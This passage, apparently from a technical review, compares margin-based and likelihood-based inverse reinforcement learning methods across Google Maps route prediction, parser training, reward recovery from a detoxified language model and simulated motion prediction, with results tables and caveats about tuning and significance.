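3. From every state on the demonstrated route, the planner simulates H random choices with these probabilities and then follows the best route.
4. The update compares these simulated trips with trips that begin with the driver's actual next action, continue with H − 1 random choices and then follow the best route.

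With H = 1, the method is Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, and as H goes to infinity it becomes maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. With H = 0, nothing is random, so the best routes from successive states on the demonstration cancel in pairs. The update then compares the demonstrated route with the best route from the starting point, which is the perceptron update. As in the zero-temperature limit, one has to add the task cost separately to get maximum margin planning.

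The three-route town shows the effect of the horizon. Routes A and B share a first segment, and route C is separate. The table gives the model's probability for each route at ε = 1 without a task cost. Each value is the product of the probabilities of the choices along that route.

| Horizon H | Shared first segment | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.548 | 0.333 | 0.119 |
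| 2 or more | 0.922 | 0.574 | 0.348 | 0.078 |

At H = 1, the first choice depends on A's score of 2 and C's score of 0, and B has no effect. At H = 2, the option of taking B raises the value of the shared segment. No route in this town involves more than two choices, so longer horizons give the same result as H = 2.

Lowering the temperature makes every choice on the trip less random, whereas shortening the horizon H leaves the next H choices about as random as before and removes the randomness from all later ones. With three actions per state and H = 10, the soft value exceeds the best score by at most 11ε, compared with about 109ε when all the choices on an average Google Maps trip are soft. The value also stays finite for every finite H, so loops can't make the loss diverge.

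### Driving accuracy in nine cities

Barnes and colleagues scored only the highest-reward route, the one a navigation service would recommend, and counted it as correct only if it matched the driver's route exactly. The table gives the percentage of correct driving routes for four kinds of reward.

| Reward | Margin planning | Bayesian | Maximum entropy | Receding horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 42.44 | 45.24 | 45.21 | 45.52 |
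| Neural network | 42.41 | 46.17 | 45.44 | 46.26 |
| One parameter per road segment | 48.53 | 49.00 | 49.22 | 49.26 |
| Network plus segment parameters | 46.82 | 49.88 | 50.07 | 50.30 |

Margin planning came last with every reward. The smallest gap between it and maximum entropy was 0.69 points, almost six times the standard error for the 360,000 validation trips in these cities, so random variation in which trips were chosen can't explain it. The strict scoring doesn't explain it either, because although margin planning's task cost gives credit for partial overlap, its routes also overlapped less with the drivers' routes than maximum entropy's did for all four rewards.

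With a linear reward, margin planning matched slightly fewer driving routes than the costs it started from, which engineers had tuned by hand and which matched 42.74 percent. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, margin training raised the match rate from 44.75 to 46.87 percent, while maximum entropy reached 49.14 percent.

The choice of reward model affected accuracy more than the choice of loss. Compared with the linear reward, giving each road segment its own parameter raised accuracy by 6.1 points for margin planning and 4.0 points for maximum entropy. These parameters can correct mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, for example, the map data marked a good route as private property because of a gate that nobody closes, and training gave the gated segment a large positive reward.

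Segment parameters also narrowed the gap between margin planning and maximum entropy from 2.8 points to 0.7, as one would expect if missing features caused some of the apparent inconsistency in the drivers' choices. But the gap widened to 3.3 points when the reward combined the network with the segment parameters, because margin planning lost accuracy while the other methods gained. The combined reward should be able to represent nearly everything the segment parameters can, so the drop in accuracy probably came from a problem in training.

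Higher route accuracy did not always come with better probability estimates. Under maximum entropy, moving from the linear reward to segment parameters raised accuracy from 45.2 to 49.2 percent, but the average negative log-likelihood on validation trips also rose, from 4.4 to 26.7. The increase is nearly the same under the Bayesian and receding-horizon methods, so the cause is the reward model, not the choice among these three methods.

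### What the comparison isolates

Most of the improvement over margin planning appears at H = 1, so a single random choice seems to give most of the benefit. With a linear reward, the Bayesian method gains 2.80 points over margin planning, and the receding horizon adds another 0.28. With the combined reward, the gains are 3.06 and 0.42 points.

However, going from H = 0 to H = 1 also removes the task cost and changes what each trip contributes to training. Margin planning compares the demonstrated route with one rival route per trip, while the Bayesian method compares the driver's action with the alternatives at every state along the route. An average driving trip has about 100 segments. Barnes and colleagues did not test softmax-margin, which would have kept the task cost while making the choices random.

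The settings are another reason for caution. Barnes and colleagues tried margins of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for margin planning and temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 for the Bayesian and maximum entropy methods. They used a single regularization strength for the segment parameters, but changing the temperature or the margin changes the effective regularization, so the methods were probably not equally well regularized. Margin planning also needed a fixed cost on every segment, which may have biased its plans towards routes with fewer segments.

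The receding horizon's advantage over the next-best method is much less certain than margin planning's disadvantage. With the combined reward, the advantage is 0.23 points for driving (p = 0.051) and 0.18 points for two-wheelers (p = 0.122). Barnes and colleagues call both gains statistically significant, but neither meets the usual threshold of 0.05. They note that their test is conservative because it treats the methods' results as independent, although both methods tend to get the same trips right. However, the p-values do not account for the receding horizon method's extra setting, a horizon of 2, 10 or 100.

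The speed advantage is clearer. In a separate comparison of horizons, H = 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70 percent faster than maximum entropy. Barnes and colleagues suggest that drivers may consider many routes for the next stretch of road and only a rough best route beyond it. Overlapping routes could also help explain the accuracy. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of route and activity choice, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) note that routes with shared roads have correlated values, and that models with independent shocks at each road restrict how drivers switch between routes. Maximum entropy gives a road extra value for every variation available later in the trip, even if the variations are nearly identical, and a short horizon limits this effect.

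Tran and colleagues also separate predicting routes from recovering preferences. Held-out trips test prediction for the same population and road network. Testing whether a method has recovered what drivers want requires an intervention, such as a new toll, or data from a simulated driver whose reward is known. Barnes and colleagues found that accuracy dropped when they applied a reward learned in one region to another, and parameters tied to individual road segments can't transfer to new roads at all.

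The study's best-known result is that the receding-horizon method, with the combined reward, improved driving accuracy worldwide by a relative 15.9 percent over the hand-tuned costs. Barnes and colleagues did not train the other methods worldwide, so this result is not a comparison between margins and likelihoods.

### An early common framework

An earlier study, *Training Parsers by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Neu and Szepesvári, 2008), puts margin and likelihood methods into one framework and compares them under more varied conditions. It treats parsing as a planning problem in which a state is a partly built parse tree, an action applies a grammar rule, and the correct parse is the demonstrator's trajectory. Each rule has a reward, and the best parse is the one with the highest total reward.

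In their framework, an inverse reinforcement learning method has three parts. A dissimilarity function measures how far the behaviour under the current reward is from the demonstrations. An update direction Δ says how to reduce this distance, and a link function g determines how to apply the update:

new weights = g(g⁻¹(old weights) + αΔ),

where α is the step size. If g leaves its input unchanged, the update adds to the weights. If g is the exponential function, it multiplies them.

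Maximum margin planning uses the regularized hinge loss as its dissimilarity. Removing the task cost and the regularization penalty gives the perceptron. If the sign of each weight is known, making the perceptron's updates multiplicative gives an algorithm Syed and Schapire published in 2008. Removing the task cost, setting λ = 1 and using a special step-size rule gives Abbeel and Ng's 2004 projection method, which tries to match the demonstrator's feature counts.

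Maximum entropy uses the negative log-likelihood. Neu and Szepesvári observe that its update approaches the perceptron's when the best trajectory has nearly all the probability. Their framework therefore covers three corners of the temperature and cost-scale family, but they did not consider the fourth, softmax-margin.

They also included their own method, policy matching. It uses the same Boltzmann-rational model as Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, but minimizes the squared difference between the model's action probabilities and the demonstrator's action frequencies. This objective isn't convex in general.

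The experiments used sentences of up to 15 words from the *Wall Street Journal*, with 3,392 weights to learn, and took about 30,000 hours of processor time. Summing over all parses was too hard in this setting, so the experiments approximated maximum entropy with the 50 best parses. The table gives results with regularization, first on the standard test set and then averaged over ten splits of the data.

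| Method | Test F1 | Test sentences parsed exactly, % | Average F1 over ten splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 86.73 | 51.24 | 87.25 |
| Maximum entropy | 87.69 | 55.72 | 88.16 |
| Maximum margin | 88.11 | 52.90 | 87.91 |
| Policy matching | 88.58 | 55.80 | 88.46 |

On the standard test set, maximum margin has a higher F1 score than maximum entropy but gets fewer complete parses right. Over ten splits, maximum entropy has the higher F1 score. Without regularization, maximum margin scores higher, at 88.45 compared with 88.28 for maximum entropy. Maximum entropy, maximum margin and policy matching did not differ significantly from one another over the ten splits, but all three did significantly better than the perceptron.

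The step size could also change which method scored higher. When steps shrank in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of passes through the data, maximum entropy led maximum margin by 87.20 to 86.30 on the standard test set. With constant steps, maximum margin led by 88.03 to 87.27. Changing the step size therefore shifted maximum margin's score by 1.73 points and maximum entropy's by only 0.07. Neu and Szepesvári warn that results from a single test set can lead to false conclusions, and the same caution applies to the small differences among the three probabilistic methods in the Google Maps study.

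Maximum margin was cheaper to train, taking about 8 hours for 100 passes compared with 13 for maximum entropy.

### Recovering a reward from a language model

*Learning from Failures* compares the two losses on four language models with 135 to 410 million parameters. The researchers first trained each model to produce less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, and then tried to recover that reward from the model's behaviour. For each of 20,000 prompts, they paired a completion from the original model with one from the detoxified model and treated the detoxified model's completion as preferred.

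These demonstrations are noisy because the detoxified model's text counts as preferred even when neither text is toxic. When a larger share of the pairs contrasted toxic with non-toxic text, the learned rewards were more accurate with every method.

The margin loss required the preferred text to score at least 0.8 higher than the other, and the likelihood loss used a temperature of 1. The table gives results for the largest model. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen good text scores above a randomly chosen bad one. STARC measures the distance between the learned scores and the true ones after removing differences in scale and offset, so lower is better.

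| Training method | F1 | AUC | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.747 | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Likelihood | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Margin, extra weight on labelled errors | 0.749 | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Likelihood, extra weight on labelled errors | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Margin, extra weight on small leads | 0.770 | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Likelihood, extra weight on small leads | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

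In the first two rows, the likelihood has the better F1 score, which depends on the cutoff between good and bad text, while the margin loss ranks texts slightly better and comes closer to the true reward.

The other rows come from the paper's method, which applies a second, stricter loss to difficult pairs. It finds these pairs either by checking the learned reward against toxicity labels or by looking for pairs in which the preferred text has a small or negative lead in reward. With this extra training, the likelihood loss does better than the margin loss on all three measures, with either way of choosing pairs. Emphasizing pairs with small leads improves classification but moves both learned rewards further from the true one, so they describe less accurately what the model was trained to do.

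For difficult pairs, the margin version requires a larger lead, while the likelihood version can use a lower temperature. The paper's proof assumes that a lower temperature always increases the loss, but this is true only for pairs in the wrong order. If the preferred text trails by 0.1, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the loss from 0.744 to 0.798. If it leads by 0.1, the same change lowers the loss from 0.644 to 0.598. Adding a task cost would increase the loss in both cases.

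### Optimal demonstrations on small maps

One planning experiment comes close to separating the effects of the task cost and the soft maximum. Hengel's master's thesis, *Long-Term Motion Prediction in Traffic* (2020), compared three methods on simulated maps of 28 by 28 cells. The first uses the form of the hinge loss from Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell's *Learning to Search*, and the second uses maximum entropy. The third is a hybrid that runs the soft planner on a map that includes the task cost. Its update follows the softmax-margin gradient, except for a factor that rescales the expected visits.

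With a linear reward, the hinge loss did best and needed the fewest demonstrations. The hybrid barely improved on its starting weights unless it trained on 20 maps at once. However, those equal starting weights already gave paths averaging only 0.58 cells from the demonstrations. The maximum entropy method also updated its weights differently from the other two, which makes this comparison hard to interpret.

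The comparison with neural networks is cleaner, because all three methods updated the map in the same way. The hinge loss again did best, followed by the hybrid and then maximum entropy. According to Hengel, the hybrid differs from maximum entropy only by including the task cost, so including it helped. Replacing the soft planner with a hard one helped further. The gaps narrowed as the number of training maps rose from 200 to 800.

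This ranking is the opposite of the one in the Google Maps study, and the demonstrations may explain why. Hengel's demonstrator always took the optimal path under the true costs, so a single reward could explain every trip. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes margin methods as highly effective when one reward is clearly better than the alternatives, and this experiment fits that description. But the two studies also differ in their features, tuning and amount of data, and neither varied the demonstrator's noise alone. Hengel proposed repeating the comparison on recorded movements from the Stanford Drone Dataset, where the true costs are unknown and the demonstrators need not be optimal.
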